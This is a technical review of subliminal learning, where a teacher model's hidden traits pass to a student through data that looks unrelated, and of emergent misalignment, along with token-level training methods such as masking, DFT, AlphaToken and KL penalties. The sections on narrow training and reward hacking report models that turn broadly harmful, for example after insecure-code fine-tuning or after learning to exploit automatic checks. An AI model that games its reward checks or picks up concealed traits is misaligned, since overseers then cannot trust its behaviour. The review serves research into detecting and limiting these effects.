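Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the token positions that carry a trait. When they had differently biased teachers always write their most likely next token, the resulting datasets were almost identical and differed only at scattered "divergence tokens". Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that leaving these tokens out of the loss "largely suppresses" subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the same result more strongly, writing that leaving them out eliminates the effect.

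Weckbecker and colleagues also tested divergence tokens, using three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals per model. About 10% of the tokens were divergence tokens. They compared training on only these tokens with training on only the rest, and this split separated strong from weak transfer better than splits based on most of the gradient-based scores the study tried. One of those scores estimates how much each token contributes to the final preference. For a dog preference in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced as strong an effect as training on the whole dataset, although those tokens included only a fifth of the divergence tokens. A small share of the divergence tokens may therefore be enough to transfer a preference, in which case masking only some of them might not prevent it.

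The frequency of each number in a teacher model's output can carry much of the trait. Tang and colleagues took sequences written by an unbiased model and replaced the numbers with random ones, drawn as often as the biased teacher used them. Those frequencies were the only trace of the teacher, yet the sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of instruction-tuned models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so the importance of word order and context seems to vary between models.

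### What the student learns from them

A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as its student at the start, so the theorem about weights does not directly apply. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt has much the same effect on the teacher as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. Adding a constant to the activations is equivalent to changing a set of weights, so the reasoning above still applies.

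They estimated the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the system prompt. Students acquired almost none of the preference when they removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, but did acquire it when they added the vector without the system prompt. Fine-tuning shifted the students' own activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the behaviour.

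The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's vector to the original model never produced a preference for the animal, and students did not acquire one either.

These accounts answer different questions. Divergence tokens are the places in the data where the teacher's vector changes the text, and the student reproduces the vector because this makes that text more probable. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed this process during training. They scored each sequence by how much the biased prompt raised its log-probability relative to neutral prompts. Averaged over the teacher's own text, this score is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes what the teacher writes.

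A single sequence's score only weakly predicted how far one training step on it moved the student along the trait direction (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, the average scores of ten groups of sequences predicted the movement much better (0.77 to 0.85), though some of that improvement arises because averaging removes noise. Stronger evidence is that when Liu and colleagues penalised movement along the direction during training, the share of malicious replies from students of a misaligned teacher fell from 29.55% to 6.45%.

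### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and absent after full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer after full fine-tuning. They also reported that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the update and obscured the steering vector.

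Later experiments contradict both requirements. Feng and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased to 256. With 500,000 sequences, students at every rank acquired the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Plain gradient descent also transferred the preference with 100,000 different sequences, but not with 10,000 sequences repeated for the same number of steps.

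*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without either LoRA or an adaptive optimiser when a steering vector replaces the teacher's prompt. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia with neither. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 sequences gained almost as much log-probability on answers that express the trait at rank 256 (3.42) as at rank 8 (3.87). LoRA and Adam evidently make transfer easier to produce, but avoiding them does not rule it out.

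More surprisingly, measures that hold a model close to its starting point strengthened the transfer. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the LoRA weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student, or more so. They suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that a general preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. For each setting, they reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so the results show how strong transfer can become rather than how strong it usually is.

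The same pattern appeared in a DPO experiment that used pairs of answers from existing collections, such as Stack Exchange, instead of text written by the teacher. The researchers used a model to measure how strongly the instruction "You really love owls" favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. A student trained on these pairs mentioned owls more often. DPO teaches a model habits that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and the selection had created such a difference. On one dataset, there was hardly any transfer at a β of 0.02, and transfer was stronger at 0.16 than at 0.04, although a higher β should keep the student closer to the reference model.

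### Why sampled numbers are a weak signal

The teacher in the two-weight example writes "7" with probability 0.525 instead of 0.50. After 400 samples, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.025, as large as the difference. Training on the same samples again does not make the estimate more accurate, which may be why different sequences help more than extra passes over the same ones.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared students trained on the teacher's full probabilities at each position with students trained on one sampled token per position. Both groups saw the same text, and the trait was a known steering vector. Students given full probabilities recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences, while those given sampled tokens fell well short of that even after tens of thousands.

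The first training step pointed in nearly the same direction under both kinds of supervision. The difference developed later, because some parts of the vector barely affect the numbers. Training recovers those parts slowly and in the process amplifies the sampling error in them, which is absent when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

### When the student writes all the text

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's probabilities, using text written by the teacher (off-policy) or by the student (on-policy). In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with both kinds. They made the teacher by fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. The student started from the same model before that fine-tuning. They used the same prompts and number of steps for all three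 methods and tuned the learning rate separately for each. For SFT and off-policy distillation, an automatic filter removed misaligned responses from the teacher's text.

The table gives the share of coherent but misaligned replies from Llama-3.1-8B students. The share was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher provides | After training on varied everyday requests | After training on mathematics problems |
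|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | The sampled tokens | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Its full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Its log-probability for each sampled token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Misalignment transferred more strongly when the student wrote all the text than under SFT on everyday requests, but not on mathematics, where all three methods roughly quadrupled the original misalignment rate. Small differences between the mathematics results mean little, because a second table in the paper gives 28.0% where this one has 31.8%. Mathematics is the stricter test of whether unrelated text can carry the trait, since harmless-looking advice may still contain traces of a teacher's attitude that a filter misses.

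One might have expected on-policy text to protect the student, as it did in the experiments on forgetting. The gradient shows why it does not. On-policy distillation works like reinforcement learning in which each token v gets its own score,

a(v) = log π_T(v) − log π(v)

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's. If we count only the score at the token's own position, the average push on v is

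π(v) · ( a(v) − ā )

where ā is the student's average score at that point. Suppose the student opens with "Well" 30% of the time and the teacher does so 50% of the time. "Well" then scores 0.51, "Sure" scores −0.34 and the average is −0.08, so "Well" gets an average push of 0.3 × 0.59, or about 0.18. SFT on the teacher's text would give 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. Under a reward for the correct answer, the average push was zero.

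This kind of training leaves no token unrewarded, because the score depends on every word choice, including those that make no difference to the task. The zero under reinforcement learning required a reward that doesn't depend on wording, so training on the model's own text is not enough to prevent side effects.

The same formula may explain why on-policy distillation can pass on a trait better than SFT. Once the student matches the teacher, every score is zero and the updates stop. Under SFT, a perfectly matched student would still get random updates that depend on which tokens the teacher sampled.

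Askin and colleagues removed misaligned responses from the student's text before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the samples. After three epochs, the student was as misaligned as without the filter. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the student occasionally writes something harmful and the teacher's score reinforces it.

They also had teachers score text that the teachers had not written. In one experiment, the teacher supplied its probabilities for the reference solutions that come with the mathematics problems, which neither model had written. Students still gave misaligned replies 21.8% of the time. In another, with Qwen3-14B, the scores mattered far more than the text. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored responses from a model misaligned on sports summaries, the student averaged 51.7% misaligned replies, against 52.8% when the teacher scored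 its own responses. When the sports model scored the medical model's responses, the rate was only 12.8%.

Full probabilities can also reveal a trait directly. A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" slightly more probability throughout ordinary text, and the student can copy this even if the word never appears. Tang and colleagues tested this leak with on-policy distillation on ordinary web text. When they removed 43 animal names from the loss, the transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. The on-policy method in the table is less exposed to the leak because the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote.

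### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Subliminal learning involves text that looks harmless, but a related effect starts from text that is visibly bad and concerns only one narrow subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to finish a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person. The model wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

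The misbehaviour spreads more to some prompts than to others. Askin and colleagues built a dataset from three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned a model on harmful responses for one combination at a time. Misalignment usually spread more to prompts with the same task and a new topic than to prompts with the same topic and a new task. Advice and tutoring were an exception. Misalignment spread strongly from each to the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. For example, one student of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned replies to 74.8% of requests for medical advice and 45.2% of requests for financial tutoring.

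Some tasks also give a model more opportunity for misconduct than others. A model can easily give a harmful answer to an open question about a risky investment, while a faithful summary of a mathematical passage can hardly be harmful. To control for this, Askin and colleagues trained a small model on artificial sequences where each task had two equally valid answers, one of which they labelled "misaligned". Task similarity again mattered more than topic similarity. The effect also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well.

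The shared-weights formula predicts that a change spreads most to prompts that the network represents similarly to the training prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. The more a test prompt's internal representation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar the changes fine-tuning made to both.

### Does stopping early prevent it?

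Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They ran each comparison with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while three others did so with one.

In the seven affected runs, the last checkpoint before the difference from the secure-code copy became significant fell between steps 8 and 36 of 40. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% (range 75% to 100%) of what they would eventually learn about writing insecure code. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were not available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

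Early stopping therefore seems to have few drawbacks, but it requires the trainer to measure the side effect at every checkpoint. A difference that is not yet statistically significant may also still be real. The method worked less well with medical data, where it avoided untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. In most of their runs, misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the training data fell, and none of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a noticeably better-aligned model at the same loss. The two results may be compatible. A model can reach its final score on a task while its loss is still falling, because it continues to learn the exact wording of the examples. Stopping when the score levels off would sacrifice little task performance and avoid some of the misalignment, even if every reduction in loss adds to it.

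### Doubts about the phenomenon

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it by training on good advice. Forty examples seemed to be enough, and the model even stayed aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time. Much of the apparent result had come from response length, which was not part of the intended lesson.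 The experiment covers only one model, but it is a reason to be cautious about other reports of easy recovery, including the finding by Askin and colleagues that good examples of almost any task restored alignment.

Language models generated most of these datasets, so subliminal learning could in principle contribute to the broad misalignment they cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore used answers that people had posted to chemistry questions online. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so a model's hidden traits cannot be the only cause. Training on the most upvoted answers also caused some, though less. Part of the measured effect may therefore arise because fine-tuning in general weakens earlier safety training. Researchers need a comparison such as Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code copy to separate this from the effect of the data's content.

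### When the reward favours bad conduct

Most of these experiments used SFT, but reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. In a 2025 study of its production reinforcement learning, Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in the automatic checks, also became misaligned more broadly. Askin and colleagues cite research on such production training in which filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the later misalignment.

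Sampling from the model itself does not prevent this, because training rewards tokens that help the model cheat, and the resulting change can spread to other prompts through the shared weights.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closest to comparing the two objectives. For SFT, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad code or advice. For reinforcement learning, they trained o3-mini on about the same number of similar prompts, using an automatic grader that rewarded vulnerable code or inaccurate advice. Both methods could produce emergent misalignment, but one reinforcement learning run, on health advice, never reached a high reward and showed none.

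However, the prompts were not identical and the two methods started from different models, so the results cannot show which objective spreads misconduct more for the same amount of learning. Askin and colleagues matched the prompts and the amount of training, but they did not test DPO or reinforcement learning with a task reward. None of the studies described here compares all three objectives on matched data. A fair test would have one model answer a fixed set of prompts. Researchers would use the same grader to pick the worst answers for SFT, form pairs for DPO and set the reward for reinforcement learning. They would then compare the results at equal skill on the narrow task.

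## Which methods keep an update to the intended tokens, and what do they cost?

To limit side effects without giving up their objective, trainers can leave tokens out of the loss, give them less weight, penalise distance from the starting model, or attach the reward to particular tokens. Stopping early, masking divergence tokens and running SFT on freshly sampled responses also help in some cases, as earlier sections described. None of these methods fully confines the change to the intended tokens, because every prediction depends on the same weights.

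### Masking the prompt

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* reports tests of 35 combinations of its separate weights for prompts and responses, each used to fine-tune five models on each of three datasets. The usual mask, which limits training to responses, never had the best average score over five benchmarks. The best combination beat it by 6.55% on average.

That figure is biased toward the alternatives because it compares one fixed setting with the best of many, which was apparently chosen using the same benchmarks. The gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Masking looks better when the benchmarks are considered individually. Only five of the 35 combinations mask the prompt completely, but a combination from this group scored highest in 32 of 75 cases, about three times as often as expected by chance. Those five differ only in the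 response weight, which scales the whole loss and acts much like the learning rate. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from the size of the updates.

According to the same paper, two earlier studies found that training on prompts helps mainly when responses are short or examples are few. It may also help in languages the model knows less well. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B trained on 30,000 synthetic examples with and without masking the prompts. The average score was 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. Excluding English and French, it was 29.7 with masking and 31.8 without.

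Masking also has a privacy benefit that such scores don't measure. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that masking made near-verbatim extraction of the training questions less common in every model and dataset tested, but did not remove the risk. The risk probably remains partly because responses often repeat parts of the question.

Masking a single token can also affect how safe a model is after later fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) added an invented marker word to a training corpus. One model learned to predict the marker, while the other had it masked and saw it only as context. Both behaved equally well until they were fine-tuned on risky advice, after which the model trained with the mask was markedly safer. The paper does not explain why.

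### Masking text that the model did not write

*What Broke & Why* warns that training agents on tool output reinforces or suppresses text the model had no control over. This is a good reason to keep tool output out of the policy gradient, but a weaker reason to keep it out of SFT, where predicting the output can teach the model what its commands do.

In the terminal experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the benefit of including output in SFT carried over to a different kind of task, 225 code-editing exercises in six programming languages. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with output included solved 1.0% of them in a single attempt after SFT and 13.9% after GRPO. With output masked, it went from 1.4% to 9.7%. A control trained first on output alone and then on commands alone reached only 10.0%, so learning both together seems to matter.

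The 8-billion-parameter model had already lost some single-attempt success at terminal tasks. Raising the weight on output lowered its single-attempt success further but improved the chance that at least one of eight attempts worked.

*ECHO* (2026) describes a method that adds a separate loss for predicting terminal output during reinforcement learning. The weight on this loss must be chosen carefully, because at 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. Tool output contains identifiers and random strings that no model could predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) therefore replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, so improbable tokens affect the update far less.

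Masked text can change even when the reward favours the opposite change. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on moral arguments and masked its reasoning, so that only the answers received a policy gradient. Responses with longer reasoning tended to earn more reward, but the reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words on average, while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078. Without the mask, the reasoning grew by 47% and the answers by 17%. Each setting had only one run, so chance may have contributed, but the mask clearly did not stop the reasoning from changing. It removed the direct push towards longer reasoning, but training on the answers could still affect the reasoning through the shared weights.

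### Weighting tokens by their probability

Wu and colleagues propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) to weaken SFT's strong push on unlikely tokens. DFT multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model currently gives that token. No gradient flows through this multiplier, so the push on the target's logit falls from 1 − p to p(1 − p).

For the demonstration "Well 12", the push on "Well" falls from 0.70 to 0.21 and the push on "12" falls from 0.40 to 0.24, so the answer now gets a slightly larger push than the opener. Each reduced push equals the average push from a policy gradient that gives a reward of 1 to the target token alone.

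The table shows accuracy as a percentage. The mathematics rows average five benchmarks, HumanEval tests programming, and Natural Questions contains factual questions from real users.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
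| Natural Questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

DFT's gains in mathematics are large, but their cause is less clear. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted and so penalises a model that spreads its probability widely. If DFT mainly concentrates probability on fewer tokens, sampling an SFT model at a lower temperature might produce some of the same gain without further training.

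The theory behind DFT calls for weighting each response by the probability of the whole response, rather than weighting each token by its own probability. When Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 15.9% before training and 31.6% with token weights. Whole-response probabilities are so small that they shrink the loss almost to zero.

After DFT, more of the training tokens had either very high or very low probabilities. The least likely were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Wu and colleagues see this as a benefit because the model concentrates on words that carry meaning, but a fall in the probability of "the" is also a change to an unrewarded token.

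The formula suggests why it happens. If the training text uses token v with frequency q(v), DFT's average push on v is

π(v) · ( q(v) − Σ q(u) π(u) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the demonstrations open with "Well" 60% of the time and with "Sure" 40%. SFT moves the model towards the same 60%, whereas DFT keeps pushing "Well" up until the model always uses it. On the model's own text, where 30% of responses open with "Well", SFT has an average push of zero, but DFT pushes "Well" down by 0.084. DFT thus resists rare wordings and makes common ones more common. Where several function words would fit, one probably gains at the expense of the others.

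### Unlikely tokens that the model needs to learn

DFT slows the learning of tokens that the model gives a low probability, which can include new facts as well as odd turns of phrase. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model gives the right one a probability of 1%. With the same small learning rate, DFT needs about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise that probability to 50%. This is consistent with the result on Natural Questions, where SFT improved the model's factual answers and DFT made them slightly worse.

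Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied when such weighting helps. They used the loss 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT, and measured the average probability that a model gave the training tokens before fine-tuning. This was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles unlike anything in the original training data. This loss did much better than ordinary SFT in mathematics, about equally well in medicine, and worse on the puzzles.

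In mathematics, dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 was enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.2%, compared with 36.5% for the 1 − p loss and 22.7% for ordinary SFT. The average probability is easy to measure before training and can serve as a rough guide, but it is less useful for a dataset that mixes familiar reasoning with unfamiliar facts.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) object in *InfoSFT* that reducing the weight of unlikely tokens often suppresses the behaviour the model has yet to learn. They put most of the weight on tokens of medium probability, and report better generalisation than with SFT or likelihood-based weights, along with less forgetting. A fact to which the model assigns a very low probability would still get little weight.

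*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes a method that corrects the update after SFT. It freezes what SFT has learned and fits a multiplier for each token and each part of the network. A negative multiplier reverses part of the update, which a weight on the loss cannot do directly. The resulting models scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT in mathematics. However, the method picks the multipliers that make the model most confident. In the paper's simplest analysis, this helps when the correct answer is already ahead and does harm when it is behind.

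### Choosing tokens by their gradients

Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, choose tokens by what a training step on them would do. Each response token gets the value

value = ⟨g, g_target⟩ + λ · ⟨g, g_stay⟩

Here g is the gradient of the token's loss, and g_target is the gradient of the loss on 32 held-out examples of the new task. Their inner product measures the token's value for adaptation. As in the shared-weights formula, it is positive if a step on the token also lowers the loss on the held-out examples.

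The other term measures its value for stability. Trainers seldom have the data that taught the model its earlier abilities, so Liu and colleagues use a penalty on weight changes instead:

½ Σ F · (change in weight)²

The sum runs over all weights. F is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of text sampled from the original model, so it is large for weights that strongly affect that model's output. g_stay is the gradient of this penalty. If a weight with F = 4 has risen by 0.1, its entry in g_stay is 0.4. A token whose loss gradient is 1 at that weight would push the weight back down, which adds 0.4 to the token's stability value, while a gradient of −1 would push the weight further up and subtract 0.4.

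Both values include an estimate of the token's influence on the next 32 tokens. AlphaToken then trains on the more valuable half of the tokens in each batch and masks the rest.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on programming data. In Gemma-3-4B, ordinary SFT raised the HumanEval score from 35.4% to 58.8% but lowered the average on four general benchmarks from 51.2% to 45.2%. AlphaToken raised HumanEval to 62.2% and lowered the general average only to 50.3%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the general average fell from 45.7% to 45.5% with AlphaToken and to 40.3% with ordinary SFT, though AlphaToken's programming score was slightly lower (44.0% against 44.6%).

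AlphaToken also works with DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised Gemma's average win rate on two preference benchmarks from 20.9% to 29.6% and its general average by 0.9 points.

Masking half the tokens does not help by itself. Gemma models trained on a random half had a combined score of 48.8, below ordinary SFT's 52.0 and AlphaToken's 56.2. Using only the stability value gave 52.2% on the general benchmarks and 58.7% on HumanEval, so it was enough to preserve general ability without reducing SFT's programming gains.

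AlphaToken doesn't necessarily mask unrewarded tokens, because its held-out examples come from the same dataset as the training text and their loss covers every response token. If the author of the training text always opens with "Well", learning "Well" also lowers the held-out loss, so AlphaToken counts the opener as valuable for adaptation. The stability term might offset this, but only if the change in wording moves weights with a large F. The experiments tested the model's abilities but didn't check for changes in wording or hidden traits.

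### What a KL penalty does to an unrewarded token

A KL penalty needs no list of important tokens. The trainer maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives the relation behind DPO, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J, as RLHF Book does in an equivalent derivation, gives

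J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π*. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

For an opener u, adding up the probabilities of all responses that begin with it gives

π*(u) = π_ref(u) · E[ exp(r/β) | u ] / Z

where the average is over the reference model's continuations after u. If the opener has no bearing on the reward, this average is the same after every opener and equals Z. The two cancel, and π*(u) = π_ref(u).

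In the two-token example with β = 0.5, a correct answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, before normalization. "12" therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 7.39 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4), about 0.92. "Sure 12" ends with probability 0.64 and "Sure 13" with 0.06, so "Sure" stays at 0.70.

The penalty corrects random drift more slowly when β is small. Suppose the probability of "Well" has drifted from 0.3 to 0.5. With β = 0.5, the penalty pushes the token's logit down by about 0.11. With β = 0.01, the push is only 0.002, much smaller than the random pushes of about 0.06 in a group of 16 responses.

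The protection is also incomplete. If "Well" leads to "12" 80% of the time and "Sure" leads to it 60% of the time, the best policy uses "Well" 35% of the time instead of 30%. The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

The penalty limits how much a model can improve. With a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For β = 0.5, this raises a 60% success rate to 92%, but a 0.1% success rate to only 0.7%. With β = 0.1, the 0.1% rate could rise to 96%. A strong penalty therefore limits improvement most on problems that the starting model almost never solves.

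RLHF Book reports that several recent recipes have no KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it so the model would improve faster, and Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it. The lecture does not include the size of the drop in reward.

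The penalty is also less necessary when automatic checks supply the reward. A policy can exploit a learned reward model's errors by moving far from its starting point, and a reliable check has fewer errors to exploit. In long agent runs, the more pressing problem is that the model being trained drifts away from the model that sampled the text. The newer recipes therefore mask tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models.

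That keeps the updates stable but does not pull the model towards its starting point, so an opener can still change a lot over many small updates. The experiments on forgetting suggest that omitting the penalty often does little harm to other abilities, but they did not measure changes in wording.

Trainers can also combine a penalty with token weights in SFT. According to *PriFT* (2026), a method called ASFT adds a penalty to DFT to keep the model close to its original version.

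### Giving each token its own reward

In *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding only the whole response makes noise build up over long reasoning. Their method improved Qwen2.5 models' average accuracy in mathematics by about 2% over GRPO. It replaces each token's probability ratio with the geometric mean of the ratios over the response. Despite its name, it still gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the gain is not evidence that finer-grained rewards help.

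This averaging weakens clipping's limit on a single unrewarded token. Suppose "Well" has risen from 0.3 to 0.45 and the probabilities of the other 99 tokens in the response are unchanged. GRPO would have stopped pushing "Well" up at 0.36. The geometric mean of the 100 probability ratios is only 1.5^(1/100), or about 1.004, so the push continues.

A true token-level reward would score each token by how much it changes the chance of success. An irrelevant opener would score zero, so its own position would contribute nothing to the update in any response. With one reward for the whole response, the contributions from that position cancel only on average. If "Well" instead raised the chance of a correct answer from 66% to 80%, it would score 0.80 − 0.66 = 0.14.

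Trainers don't know these success rates and have to estimate them. They can sample many continuations from the same point, but with 16 continuations and a success rate of about 60%, the standard error is 0.12, almost as large as the effect of "Well". Repeating this for thousands of tokens takes a lot of compute. Having a second model grade whole steps, such as lines of working, takes less.

If the grades are accurate, a good step in a failed solution is no longer penalized for a later mistake. But a grader's scores can also depend on wording, in which case the grader acts as an unintended language reward. Suppose it scores "Well" 0.1 higher than "Sure" for no good reason. "Well" then gets an average push of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021 in every update. If its probability stayed near 0.3, these pushes would add up to 2.1 over 100 updates, nearly four times the typical random drift with a single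 reward and groups of 16. Sampling more responses reduces the noise but not this bias.

The way trainers combine the grades can add another bias. If every valid step gets 0.1 and the trainer adds up the scores, an eight-step solution gets twice the reward of an equally good four-step one. Training then encourages the model to write more steps.
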